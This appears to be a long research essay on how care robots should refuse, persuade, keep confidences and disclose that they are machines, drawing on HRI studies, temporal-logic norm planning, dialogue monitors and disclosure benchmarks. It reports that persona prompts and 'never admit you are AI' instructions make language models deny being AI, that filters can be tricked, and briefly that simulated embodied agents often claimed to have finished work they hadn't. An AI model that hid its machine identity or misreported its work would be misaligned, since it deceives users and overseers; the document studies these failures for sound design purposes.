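Jackson and Williams (2018) argued that the design of robot dialogue systems could make robots seem willing to do things they would refuse to do. *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) explains that these systems asked for clarification as soon as they found an ambiguous phrase, before any other software checked whether the request was acceptable. If someone told such a robot to punch "the student", it would ask "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" and refuse only after hearing the answer. Refusing to punch Alice still leaves open that it would have punched Bob. By Grice's maxims, the question implies that the robot is willing to punch at least one of them, because a cooperative speaker asks only for information that matters, and the answer wouldn't matter if the robot was going to refuse anyway.

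Jackson and Williams tested whether people draw this inference and whether it changes their own standards. In their first experiment, 60 people read online about a robot with two important laboratory computers in front of it. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. About half then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask "Should I destroy the one on the left or the one on the right?" The others imagined the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "destroy". Everyone then repeated both ratings. A second experiment, with 58 people, used videos of the robot Pepper and the words "knock over".

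In both experiments, people who encountered the improper exchange came to find the damage more acceptable, and to think that the robot did too. In the video experiment, both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than in the control group, which is a large effect.

The robot's question may not have caused the change, because the two groups also heard different commands. Someone who calmly asks a robot to knock over a computer may give the impression that the computer is already broken. Jackson acknowledges this problem, and a later experiment with 80 people partly solves it. Everyone watched the same person ask Pepper to steal a cash box. In one video, Pepper asked whether the person meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible and rated the robot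 as more intelligent. The difference in permissibility could mean that the question weakened the norm against stealing or that the refusal strengthened it. The video with the question also stopped before Pepper would have refused, and that refusal might have undone some of the question's effect.

All three experiments measured ratings given straight after a short text or video, so they can't show whether anyone would behave worse, or for how long. They also can't show that any effect is specific to robots. *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* acknowledges that its experiments never tested a human asking the same question.

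Jackson's remedy is for the robot to check every interpretation of a request before replying. If none is both acceptable and feasible, the robot explains why. If only one is, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one and does it. If several are, it asks only about those. A robot asked for "the vase" might say that it will fetch the plastic one because it mustn't move the fragile one. It could be wrong if the person meant a third vase that it can't see, so Jackson suggests waiting for confirmation when a mistake would be serious.

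A robot that uses KnowNo to decide when to ask needs the same check, because a probable option can still be improper. Robots that run on newer language models may not process requests in the fixed order that Jackson criticised, so their makers would have to test whether these robots make the same mistake.

### Five reasons to refuse

A robot that checks requests before acting on them also needs to explain its refusals. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz) describes early work on a robot that could reject an instruction and explain why. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists the five conditions that Briggs and Scheutz think an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it. In the home where it works, the care robot would need to give a different answer depending on which condition an instruction failed.

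| Condition | Request | Honest refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: it knows how to do the task | "Descale the kettle." | "I don't know how. Could you show me?" |
| Capacity: it is physically able to do it | "Get the suitcase off the wardrobe." | "I can't reach that high." |
| Priority and timing: it is free to do it now | "Fetch the post." | "I'm watching the pan. I'll go in five minutes." |
| Social role: its role obliges it to do it | A neighbour says, "Come and move my sofa." | "I work for her, so you'd have to ask her." |
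| Permissibility: doing it breaks no norm | A neighbour says, "Read me her letter." | "No. Her letters are private." |

The reason matters because it tells people whether to teach the robot, find someone taller, wait, ask the woman, or drop the matter. A false reason leads them to try the wrong thing. If the robot told the neighbour that it couldn't read the handwriting, he might hold the letter closer to its camera.

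Sometimes a robot has more than one reason to refuse a request. Jackson argues that it should give the moral reason even if it is also unable to do what was asked, because "I can't open that drawer" suggests that it would take someone's money if it could. "Can't" is also ambiguous when a robot says it, since its maker may have programmed it to be unable to do what it isn't allowed to do. "I won't" or "I'm not allowed to" is clearer.

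The condition about social roles is easy to overlook. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a robot that follows a stranger in the street when he asks it to. Another robot hears a builder ask for one more plank and rips one off the neighbour's fence. Both robots understand the words and can act on them, but the first doesn't understand who can give it orders, or the second what belongs to whom.

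A robot could avoid an awkward refusal by agreeing to a task and then not doing it. Briggs and colleagues warn that this is deceptive and gives people a wrong idea of the robot, and that people can lose trust in it when they find out. It would also leave the person who asked thinking that the request was fine.

People sometimes give way when a robot objects. In experiments by Briggs and Scheutz, participants told a small robot to knock down towers of drinks cans, including one it had just built. The robot protested about that tower and eventually acted distressed, but it would obey after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. The effect appeared with humanoid and non-humanoid robots, and with speech and text. However, a hidden person controlled the robots. The protest also came with a display of distress, so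 the results don't show how well a moral reason alone would have worked.

### Matching the refusal to the request

An agent that refuses a request on moral grounds also implies that the person shouldn't have asked. In politeness theory, a person's "positive face" is their wish for others to approve of them and what they want, and their "negative face" is their wish to act without interference. A moral refusal threatens positive face and may threaten negative face. Briggs and colleagues proposed that the threat should be proportional to the gravity of the request.

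In one experiment, 58 Americans watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two people the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint on how to win or to check whether the absent player's wallet has any money in it. Pepper responds with a pointed question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

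Participants thought Pepper's response was appropriate only when its harshness matched the seriousness of the request. They found the rebuke much too harsh for someone who wanted a hint, and they liked the robot less afterwards. They found the question too mild a response to the request about the wallet, though the evidence for this was weaker and they didn't clearly like the robot less. Briggs and colleagues suggest that an unsure robot should choose the milder response, at least if being liked is the goal. But when a request is serious, the robot shouldn't put being liked first, because a mild reply may leave the person thinking that it doesn't much object.

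Neither reply changed how permissible people thought the requests were, perhaps because neither implied that the robot would eventually comply. If so, a robot can refuse gently as long as the refusal is clear. However, the participants were watching someone else be refused, so they may have minded the rebuke less than if it had been meant for them.

The wording should depend on more than how serious the wrong is. Briggs and colleagues draw on a theory in which blame depends on whether someone caused a wrong, meant to, and had a good reason. A robot often can't be sure of any of these. If the woman asks it to open a parcel that belongs to the neighbour, she may think the parcel is hers. The robot could say "That one has next door's name on it", which gives her the reason without accusing her.

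### What respect adds to "helpful, honest, harmless"

Developers often train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) argue that these criteria mostly cover what a system says and miss how it treats the person it is talking to. Their example is a fitness app that says "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" The figure may be accurate and the words are friendly, but the remark sounds like mockery.

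They propose respect as a further standard. By this they mean recognising someone as a person, which is different from admiring her. They draw on Kant's principle that people are never merely means, on person-centred care in medicine, and on psychological research suggesting that people do worse when others undermine their sense of autonomy, competence or connection. From these sources they derive duties to affirm a user's autonomy, competence and self-worth:

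- **Autonomy:** The system shouldn't manipulate people or act on their behalf without permission, and it should let them negotiate how it speaks to them and helps them.
- **Competence:** It should speak clearly and politely, avoid baby talk, and wait for someone to ask before giving extra help.
- **Self-worth:** It should take what people say seriously and remember subjects that hurt them. It should say "sorry" only if it can actually learn from the mistake.

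These duties apply to much of what a care robot does. Explaining the television remote to the woman every evening may be correct and harmless, but it treats her as incapable on the days when she remembers how to use it. If the nurse asks the robot how the woman slept while she is sitting there, the robot could turn to her and let her answer. Respect also affects when and how the robot should correct her. If she says in passing that it's Tuesday when it's Wednesday, the robot can let it go. If she is putting her coat on for a Tuesday appointment, it should say "It's Wednesday today", without asking whether she has forgotten again.

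The duties can conflict with other things she needs. A robot that always waited to be asked would not warn her as she walked towards a wet floor. To remember what upsets her, it would have to keep sensitive information, which conflicts with the principle of collecting as little data as possible. Alberts and colleagues intend the duties as prompts for designers rather than fixed rules, so designers have to use their own judgement to resolve these conflicts.

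A deeper problem is that several of the duties concern a person's sense of autonomy or competence. If someone wanted to cook and could do so safely, a company could have its robot offer her a choice of soup or a sandwich instead. She might feel in charge, although the company had decided that she wouldn't cook. Respect should require letting her make that decision herself.

Some philosophers doubt that a robot can be respectful at all. Alberts and colleagues discuss Dina Babushkina's view that robots only convey the attitudes of the people behind them. They reply that a language model can say things its designers didn't foresee, and that users can feel slighted whether or not anyone intended it. The people behind a robot are still responsible for finding out whether users feel slighted and for changing the robot if they do.

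### Argument, nudging and manipulation

Care often involves persuasion, because people put off drinking, walking and taking tablets. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), a paper on animal-like characters, describes the research field of persuasive technology using a common definition: systems designed to change attitudes, intentions or behaviour without coercion. This definition would be too weak as an ethical standard, because much manipulation involves no coercion.

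Suppose the nurse wants the woman to drink more water. The robot could give her an argument, such as that her tablets can dehydrate her, which she can weigh, question or reject. It could also put a full glass beside her chair. This is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. If the robot said "I went to all that trouble and you haven't touched it", it would be manipulating her, because it would be using guilt and falsely claiming that fetching the water had been trouble for it.

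One way to tell acceptable persuasion from unacceptable persuasion is to ask whether the method would still work if the robot explained it. A robot can say "I've put the water here so that you'll remember it" and the reminder will still work, but saying "I'm saying this to make you feel guilty" would undermine the attempt. The test doesn't catch some kinds of pressure that are applied openly, such as a robot reminding someone every five minutes until she gives in.

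*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a systematic review, reports how often research robots persuade people by means other than argument. In nine studies, or 24%, the robot used social bonding, such as calling people by name, and in nine it personalised its persuasion. In five, it kept eye contact while persuading. In three, it appealed to what other people do, and in three it used reciprocity, as when a robot told participants to exercise and asked them to teach it something in return. Robots also made a "cheers" gesture to get people to drink water.

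Some of these methods are harmless. The "cheers" gesture is a friendly nudge, and "Most people on this tablet need extra water" is a fair argument if it's true. Reciprocity is more doubtful because it relies on people feeling they owe something to a machine that may need nothing from them. Using her name is ordinary courtesy, but a bond built over months gives the robot influence that a company could later use to sell her something.

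### Whether a body adds influence

Several studies suggest that people respond more to a robot in the room than to the same agent on a screen. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which a physical body improved people's perceptions of an agent and sometimes their performance. It also cites healthcare research in which participants trusted robots more than tablets and followed the robots' instructions more. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, by Arnold and Scheutz, describes preliminary work by Jamy Li suggesting that presence matters more than physical form. Robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen, and people regarded on-screen robots and animated characters similarly.

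People may not notice when a robot influences them. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), one participant found the robot "too robot-like" to be persuasive but followed all three of its suggestions. The study was too small to show whether the robot's appearance made a difference, and it found no sign that the robot changed anyone's broader attitudes.

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people comes from text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems kept this advantage even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and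 could win £1,000 bonuses.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could tie with an AI system that was limited to human reply speed and message length. A robot that talks aloud already has roughly those limits, so a spoken conversation might remove much of the advantage, though the robot's physical presence might restore some of it. The experiments didn't test either possibility, so their results aren't findings about robots.

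Tailoring a message to its listener may increase its persuasiveness less than people fear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results: one study found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while a larger set of experiments found only small effects and attributed most of the persuasion to factual detail. But a home robot has more ways to persuade than a chatbot because it can also choose when to speak, such as when the listener is tired or has just had bad news.

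Persuading people with information can overwhelm them, even though it sounds like argument, the most respectful method. Someone with memory loss can't check 20 facts as a care robot lists them, and she may agree because she has lost track. The robot should give her only one or two reasons that matter, even if a longer list would be more likely to change her mind.

### The case against moralising robots

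Jackson and Williams hope that robots will strengthen good norms as well as avoid weakening them. If a robot's question can make theft seem more acceptable, a well-phrased refusal might make it seem less acceptable. Critics can accept the evidence and still worry about robots influencing people's norms in this way.

One objection is paternalism. Arnold and Scheutz describe a robot that enforces the rules in a senior centre's common area, where a resident has begun eating sugary food against the wishes of her family and doctors. The woman in our example is in her own home. If she wants a third biscuit, the robot can tell her once about her blood sugar, provided the nurse has asked it to and the woman has agreed. Commenting on every biscuit would treat her like a child, and she can't easily get away from a robot in her home.

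Briggs and colleagues point out that societies hold different norms and weigh them differently, although they cite evidence that people's expectations of robots agree in some life-and-death dilemmas. The experiments on clarifying questions and tact used only American participants, so people elsewhere might accept a rebuke that these participants found too harsh, or feel severely reproached by a question that they found too mild. Some researchers, including Williams, have turned to Confucian role ethics, which derives duties from relationships such as parent and child rather than from universal rules. A robot designed this way might refuse a grandchild differently from a grandmother. But roles can be unjust, and a robot that learned them from a household could enforce a husband's authority over his wife.

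It is also unclear whose norms the robot would enforce. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether it works for the person it is talking to, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. A care company might call any behaviour good if it makes a client cheaper to look after. Jackson and Williams leave it to moral philosophers to decide which norms are desirable and advise against giving robots any single moral framework without long deliberation. Their advice is sensible, but companies are already selling robots, and philosophers are unlikely to agree in time to guide them.

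These objections are much stronger against correcting people than against refusing them. A robot that refuses to read out a private letter is limiting its own conduct, and somebody has to set those limits whatever it does, but a robot that lectures the neighbour on his character is trying to change him. By default, then, the robot should refuse when it has to, give the reason briefly, and not comment on his character. If he tries to take the letter, the robot should tell the letter's owner, because she has a right to know.

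### "Don't tell the nurse I fell"

The woman has got up off the bathroom floor and says this to the robot. Before it discusses secrets, it should ask whether she is hurt or hit her head, and call for help if she needs it. It should avoid asking "Do you mean today's fall or the one on Sunday?", because that would suggest it might keep one of them secret.

The robot has good reasons to keep her fall secret, as she asks. It's her body, and an adult who runs her own household can normally decide what to tell a nurse. She may be afraid of losing her home. A friend might well keep the secret. If the robot doesn't, she may hide the next fall from it by shutting the bathroom door.

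But the nurse expects to hear about falls, so the robot's silence would mislead her into thinking that there hadn't been one, and she might leave the woman on a tablet that is making her dizzy. Arnold and Scheutz discuss a similar case, in which a resident asks a robot to keep something about her health and treatment from her family and doctors. They suggest that it may be better for the robot to state the limits of its confidentiality and disappoint her than to avoid the conflict for the sake of a bond that can't exist.

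The robot's reply depends largely on what she agreed to. If she accepted fall reports when the robot arrived, it can say "I can't keep a fall from the nurse. She's relying on me to tell her. Would you like to tell her yourself when she comes at three?" This bases the refusal on the robot's role and lets her choose how the nurse finds out. The robot has no reason to rebuke her, because she is frightened and has done nothing wrong. To persuade her, it could honestly add that the nurse may be able to find out why she fell. It shouldn't say that the nurse will be hurt, or that people who hide falls end up in care homes.

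The woman can also end the arrangement. The nurse then needs to know that the robot will no longer report falls, so that she doesn't take a lack of reports to mean that the woman hasn't fallen. The robot should still tell the nurse about this fall, because it happened while she was relying on the reports. If the company set up the reporting without asking the woman, her objection is much stronger. The robot should still get help if she is injured, but otherwise it should tell the nurse only that the woman hasn't agreed to fall reports. The company should then ask the woman properly.

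The worst response would be for the robot to promise to say nothing and then report the fall as soon as the nurse arrives. The promise would calm the woman for an afternoon, but breaking it would give her a good reason never to confide in the robot again. If she chooses to tell the nurse herself, she may forget by the time the nurse arrives. The robot can then remind her by saying, "You wanted to tell her about this morning." If the woman still says nothing, the robot should tell the nurse in front of her, giving the time of the fall and whether she hit her head. It doesn't need to mention that she asked it to keep quiet.

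## Communication norms written as software

If a care company promises a client that its robot will report a fall only if she has agreed to fall reports, the robot's software has to contain that rule in a usable form. Plain English leaves gaps that a person fills without noticing. For example, "Tell the nurse about falls" leaves open how soon to report a fall and whether a stumble against the sofa counts. Engineers can close such gaps by writing the rule in formal logic, which the robot's planning software then has to take into account. They can also have a separate program check what the robot says. Robots that run on language models get their norms mostly from training and from instructions in ordinary language.

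### One rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds time to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic treats events as a sequence of steps, with basic statements that are true or false at each step. The operator G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some later step", X means "at the next step", and U means "until".

Suppose each step is one utterance. Let *asked* mean that someone asks whether the agent is a machine, and *disclosed* that the agent says it is one. The rule that its next reply must say so is then:

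G (asked → X disclosed)

Whenever someone asks whether the agent is a machine, the agent must say at the next step that it is. If a nurse asks on the phone, "Is this a recording?" and the robot answers, "I'm the care robot, not a person," it follows the rule. If it answers, "I'm calling about her pills," it breaks the rule, even if it explains what it is two sentences later.

With F instead of X, the robot could delay the disclosure for any length of time. With X, it breaks the rule if a neighbour speaks between the question and its reply. A better version for a busy kitchen is G (asked → X (¬other U disclosed)), where *other* means that the robot says something else. The neighbour can then keep talking, but the robot's next words have to be the disclosure.

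In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) write a rule of manners for a robot vacuum cleaner as a formula. The robot has to stay silent until the person near it has stopped talking. A program can check a conversation log against such a formula, and a planner can use it to choose what the robot does.

### A robot that can discuss its rules

Kasenberg and Scheutz's group at Tufts University later built a system that can also talk about its norms. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a simulated shopping trip. A robot's owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but has given it enough money for only one. One rule requires the robot to leave the shop with everything she wants. A more important rule forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't paid for. The planner searches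 for the plan that breaks the rules least, counting each stolen or missing object separately, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

The owner can ask the system what rules it follows, what it did and which rules it broke. If she asks why, the system first checks whether her question assumes something false. For example, if she asks why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. It then checks whether it could have acted differently. If so, it works out an alternative and compares the rules broken in each case. If she asks why it didn't leave with everything, it says that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If she presses it, it explains that it would have had to buy the watch and take the glasses without paying.

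This solves a problem with language models' explanations, which can be plausible reasons made up after the fact. The robot's answer gives the same rules that chose its action.

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), by four of the same researchers, describes a robot whose rules the user can change in ordinary language. "You must not leave the store" adds a rule, and the robot replies that it has already broken it. "You may leave the store" removes the rule. "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything" makes the robot work out what it would have done, which is to walk out. If the user likes the result, she can say "Make it so" to adopt the change.

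The system cannot determine who should be allowed to change its rules. New rules also take priority over old ones, so a neighbour who told a care robot "You must read me her letters" could override the rule protecting the letters. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and making some moral norms permanent, but they left both for later work.

The part of the system that parses and produces English also accepts only one temporal operator per rule, either "always" or "eventually", although the planner can handle a wide range of temporal rules. The system therefore couldn't discuss the disclosure rule as written above, which combines "always" with "next". Engineers could get round this by defining a basic statement such as "an identity question is waiting for an answer", and forbidding the robot to talk about anything else while that statement is true. The programmer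 would then have to build into the statement's definition what the formula used to express.

The researchers tested the explanations on 89 people recruited online, who read transcripts instead of meeting a robot. Some read the system's answers, some read vague ones ("The alternative would have broken more important rules"), and others read formulas translated almost word for word into English. The system's answers gave people a better sense of what the robot meant and how it made decisions than either alternative did. People also trusted the robot's ability to follow norms more with the system's answers than with the literal translations, but the difference in trust between the system's answers and the vague ones could have been due to chance.

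### When norms conflict

The shopping robot could resolve its conflict by ranking its two rules. Conflicts are harder to resolve when a robot has many rules and can't predict what will happen. In some standard logics of obligation, a single conflict between duties implies that everything is obligatory. A planner that only tries to satisfy every rule at once has a similar problem, because if no plan can do that, it rates all plans as equally bad.

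Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend a norm for a while, at a cost. Each norm has a weight, the robot pays that weight for every step of the suspension, and costs further in the future count slightly less. Their vacuum cleaner finds broken glass while its owner is on the phone in the next room. It has four norms:

- keep the floors clean (weight 1)
- don't interrupt people (weight 5)
- don't get damaged (weight 200)
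- don't let a person get hurt (weight 40,000)

Ignoring the glass carries a penalty of at least 5,001 because the owner might step on it. Vacuuming it up would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200. Warning the owner has an 80% chance of interrupting her call, which adds about 4, and leaving the glass there permanently adds 100 for the dirty floor. That total of 103.96 is the lowest, so the robot warns her and leaves the glass.

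Interrupting her is sensible, but most owners wouldn't want the glass left on the floor for good. The robot leaves it because each future step counts 1% less than the one before. With a discount of 0.5%, the penalty for the permanently dirty floor would be about 200. The warning would then carry a slightly larger penalty than the damage, so the robot would vacuum up the glass. The discount rate may look like a technical detail, but it can decide what the robot does.

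Suppose a visitor asks the care robot how the woman's health has been. She fell on Sunday and hasn't agreed to let him know. The company wants the robot to be open with people, so leaving a question unanswered carries a penalty of 5. The penalty is 50 for revealing her health and 100 for saying something false.

| Reply | Norm it breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "She fell on Sunday." | Confidentiality | 50 |
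| "She's been fine." | Honesty | 100 |
| "I don't discuss her health. You could ask her." | Openness | 5 |

The robot correctly gives the third reply. But suppose the visitor says he is covering for the usual nurse, who is allowed to know. If the robot is 80% sure he is telling the truth, telling him carries an expected penalty of 0.2 × 50, or 10, so it still declines. At 95%, the expected penalty falls to 2.5, and the robot tells him. One in 20 of the people it told on that basis would have no right to know. A call to the nursing service would settle the matter with a minute's wait, so the planner needs that option too.

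Weights also allow small penalties to add up. If the planner predicts that the visitor will ask 11 times, refusing every time carries a total penalty of 55, while telling him once carries a penalty of 50, so the robot would tell him. The 2019 system avoids this by giving rules priorities as well as weights. Rules with the same priority can be traded off, but no number of breaches of a lower rule can justify breaking a higher one. If confidentiality ranks above openness, the robot will keep refusing however many times the visitor asks.

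Strict priorities also cause problems. A robot that puts confidentiality first would refuse to tell a paramedic which tablets the woman takes, unless someone had remembered to rank her safety above her privacy. It would also turn away the replacement nurse even if it was 99.9% sure who he was, because no amount of openness could outweigh a tiny chance of a breach.

The numbers can't be used to define what counts as revealing her health. If the company's engineers count only bad news, the robot will say "She's been fine" in a good week and "I don't discuss her health" in a bad one. The robot obeys the norm each time, but a regular visitor will soon learn that a refusal means a bad week, so the robot has to give him the same answer in both weeks.

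It is also unclear where the weights should come from. The company could ask people how serious each breach is. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected such judgements about 38,000 exchanges with chatbots. Annotators wrote 99,000 rules of thumb in plain language and rated how severe it would be to break each one and how many people would agree with it. The rules often conflicted. When a chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana for its anxiety, one rule was that breaking the law is wrong and another was that people should be able to use any treatment that works. When other annotators rated the same rules, their agreement was only fair to moderate. All 186 annotators lived in the United States, and most leaned liberal. An average of such ratings would be a weak basis for deciding what a particular woman's visitors may learn, and it would be better to ask her.

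Calculating with many norms is slow. At every step, the 2017 planner decides whether to keep or suspend each norm, so four norms give 16 combinations and 20 give more than a million. The planner must also be given the probability of each event in advance, such as someone staying on the phone. The 2019 system assumes that the result of every action is certain, which no care robot can rely on.

### A program that checks the conversation

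A separate monitor can avoid much of this planning, because it only has to judge what an agent has said. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) presents a prototype for online customer service, where a person or a chatbot may be answering. Its main inputs are the text of the replies and a knowledge base drawn from the company's code of conduct.

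In one example, a customer asks about a product's features, and the agent replies that it is environmentally friendly. One part of the monitor extracts the reply and another translates it into a logical statement. The knowledge base lists this claim as a "sensitive slogan", meaning one that a seller could use to manipulate people. The monitor applies a rule that an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and is not known to be relevant. Since the knowledge base does not list the claim as relevant, the monitor labels the reply unethical, gives its justification and notifies the agent. If someone later adds to the knowledge base that the claim is relevant, the monitor withdraws its verdict.

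Codes of conduct usually list general principles, such as honesty or accountability, rather than rules this specific. When the monitor has no rule for a case, it returns no verdict and asks a human expert to label the reply as ethical or unethical. A learning program then looks for a general rule that fits the labelled examples and adds it to the knowledge base. People can read the new rule and object to it, which is an advantage over a neural network.

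A customer who asks about a product's features may well want to hear about its effect on the environment, since they could reasonably consider that a feature. The expert has to make this debatable judgement, and the logic then applies it consistently to everyone.

A default that treats a claim as irrelevant until someone says otherwise will produce false alarms. But a similar default would be good for confidentiality. The monitor would treat a visitor as unauthorised until the records show that the woman has agreed.

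Dyoub and colleagues tested their prototype on only a very small set of examples. Its translator handles only simple sentences, and it sends an alert only after the agent has replied. They suggest that a later version could judge a reply before the customer sees it. A care robot would need this because it can't take back what it has told a visitor. A monitor that reads text would also miss a robot's other signals. If the visitor asks "Is it her heart?" and the robot declines to answer while its head droops, the gesture may give away the answer, but the transcript will show only the refusal.

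### Recognising the question

The disclosure formula specifies what must happen once *asked* is true, but another part of the software has to decide when it is true. A keyword search isn't enough, so *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), a collection of ways people might ask a system whether it is human, includes near misses. "Do you like robots?" contains the word "robot", and "Are you a doctor?" begins like "Are you a machine?", but neither asks whether the system is human. The dataset has a third label for cases where it is unclear whether a scripted disclosure would fit.

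Many people don't ask directly whether they are dealing with a person. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave 784 people from 49 countries written or spoken scenarios and asked what they would say to find out. People asked outright in only 31% of the 3,152 responses. In 18%, they asked about the other party's life, as in "Are you married?", and in 11% they set a test, such as requesting a video call. In 37%, they didn't explicitly probe at all. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. A nurse who is unsure whether a pleasant voice on the phone is human may avoid asking for the same reason.

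Someone also has to decide which questions should trigger disclosure. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system should always say what it is when a user asks "Are you a human?" or "Are you an AI assistant?" Questions about a role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?", don't trigger the rule, so that people can enjoy role-play. This distinction works for adults who chose to role-play, but it works badly for a woman with memory loss who asks the care robot "Are you the new girl?" Her question is literally about a role, but she may be asking whether a person has come to look after her, in which case "yes" would deceive her.

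It is just as hard to recognise when an agent has *disclosed* that it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues accept only an explicit statement and count evasions as failures. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), a study of models playing professionals, also accepts less direct signs, such as a reference to training data or a denial of human experience. A robot that said "I've never had a childhood" might therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

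Even a good recogniser raises many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 remarks in the woman's home are sincere questions about whether the robot is a machine. A recogniser that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will find 19 and raise about 100 false alarms. Those false alarms are tolerable for this norm because an unnecessary "I'm a robot" does little harm. If a monitor wrongly blocked the robot's speech that often, the woman would soon want it switched off.

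### Norms in training, principles and prompts

A language model is much better than a keyword rule at working out what "Are you the new girl?" means. But it follows norms because of how developers trained and instructed it, and its design doesn't guarantee that it always will.

Gausen and colleagues describe several ways to give a model the disclosure rule. Developers can reward honest answers about identity during training, though the model may learn to begin every reply with "As an AI". They can also write the rule as a principle and train the model to criticise its own answers against it. People can read and edit the principle, but it may conflict with other principles or miss unusual cases. Training on prompts designed to break the rule can make it harder to override. Developers can also add a filter that detects identity questions and supplies the disclosure or blocks an evasive reply.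 They can update the filter quickly without retraining the model, but attackers can try to trick it. If the filter is separate from the model, a company that deploys the model may remove it.

These norms appear fragile in tests. When Gausen and colleagues told six text models that they were helpful assistants, most of them said they were AI almost every time someone asked. Giving the models a simple character to play, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the disclosure rate to below 50% for most of them. An instruction never to admit to being an AI cut it to below 1.5% for all six. Adding the opposite instruction, to disclose when asked, didn't reliably help, and the rate stayed below 25%.

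*RealityTest* found the same weakness in newer models. When people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, the 17 text models disclosed it between 8% and 92% of the time, and the six speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. One sentence telling the best performers never to say they were AI reduced their rates to between 3% and 27%. These results suggest that giving a care robot a name and a warm personality could alone make it less likely to admit on the phone that it is a machine, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone.

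Neither study put the models in robots. The closest tests of honesty in embodied models are the simulated tasks described earlier, in which agents often claimed to have finished work they hadn't. In those tests, unlike in tests of disclosure, a program could check a claim against the positions of the objects.

*Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, August 2026) gives guidelines on what a robot's prompt should contain. It reviews ten recent studies of robots that ran on language models and identifies eight components that researchers should report.

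| Component | Studies that included it | Invented line for the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 9 | "You are a care robot, not a nurse." |
| Task | 6 | "Help her run her own home." |
| Handling of failure | 5 | "If you couldn't check something, say so." |
| Ethical limits | 3 | "Never use guilt to persuade her." |
| Adaptation to the user | 3 | "Use short sentences." |
| Privacy | 2 | "Don't discuss her health with visitors." |
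| Limits of its abilities | 0 | "You can't catch her if she falls." |
| Transparency | 0 | "If anyone asks, say that a language model writes your replies." |

The gaps are where a robot is most likely to mislead people. A model without information about its robot body will talk as if it had a human one, and may offer to do things the robot can't, such as carrying a wardrobe.

Ashok and colleagues also surveyed 27 experts, but each discussion group filled in one survey together, so there were only three sets of answers. The groups doubted that users can reliably recognise a robot's personality, since people miss subtle cues. They thought keeping a robot's character stable over months depended mainly on memory, because a prompt can't record what the robot and its owner have done together. A care robot with a stable character would therefore have to store a good deal about the woman, so the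 prompt's privacy rules matter more the longer she has the robot. The guidelines come with sample prompts and a demonstration, but their effect on how people perceive different robots is still untested.

### What each approach can guarantee

| Approach | What it covers | What someone can verify | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with temporal norms | Situations whose facts engineers have defined | Whether a plan satisfies the rules | The robot misreads a fact, or nobody wrote the rule |
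| Dialogue monitor | Replies it can translate into logic | Which facts and rule led to a verdict | It misses hints and gestures, or raises false alarms |
| Training and written principles | Almost any conversation | How often the model complied in tests | Its behaviour changes with the wording or the role |
| Prompts | Almost any conversation | What the prompt says, and compliance in tests | Another instruction overrides it |

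One compromise is to have a language model interpret what people say and use fixed rules to limit how the robot may respond. If the visitor asks about the woman's health, the model labels the question as medical and a rule blocks the answer. But the visitor might ask "Is she still on the little white ones?", which contains no medical word. If the model labels that question as small talk, the rule won't apply, and a proof that the robot always obeys the rule won't stop it from answering.

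Engineers should implement important norms in ways that need no interpretation. The robot can open every phone call by saying that it is a machine, which also helps people who would never have asked. When a woman asks the robot about her pills, the software can limit the answer to what is in the logs. The company can protect her medical records from a visitor by withholding them from the language model unless someone with permission to see them has signed in. The model can't reveal a record it has never received, however cleverly the visitor asks. The robot may still have seen her fall, so the same restriction has to cover its own memories of her health.

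## Communication norms in professional standards and law

A care company can choose to have its robot open every phone call by saying that it is a machine. In the European Union, the robot's maker must now legally design it so that the person who answers knows they are talking to a machine. Elsewhere, the same call may fall under a narrower law or only under voluntary guidelines.

### Guidance from professional bodies

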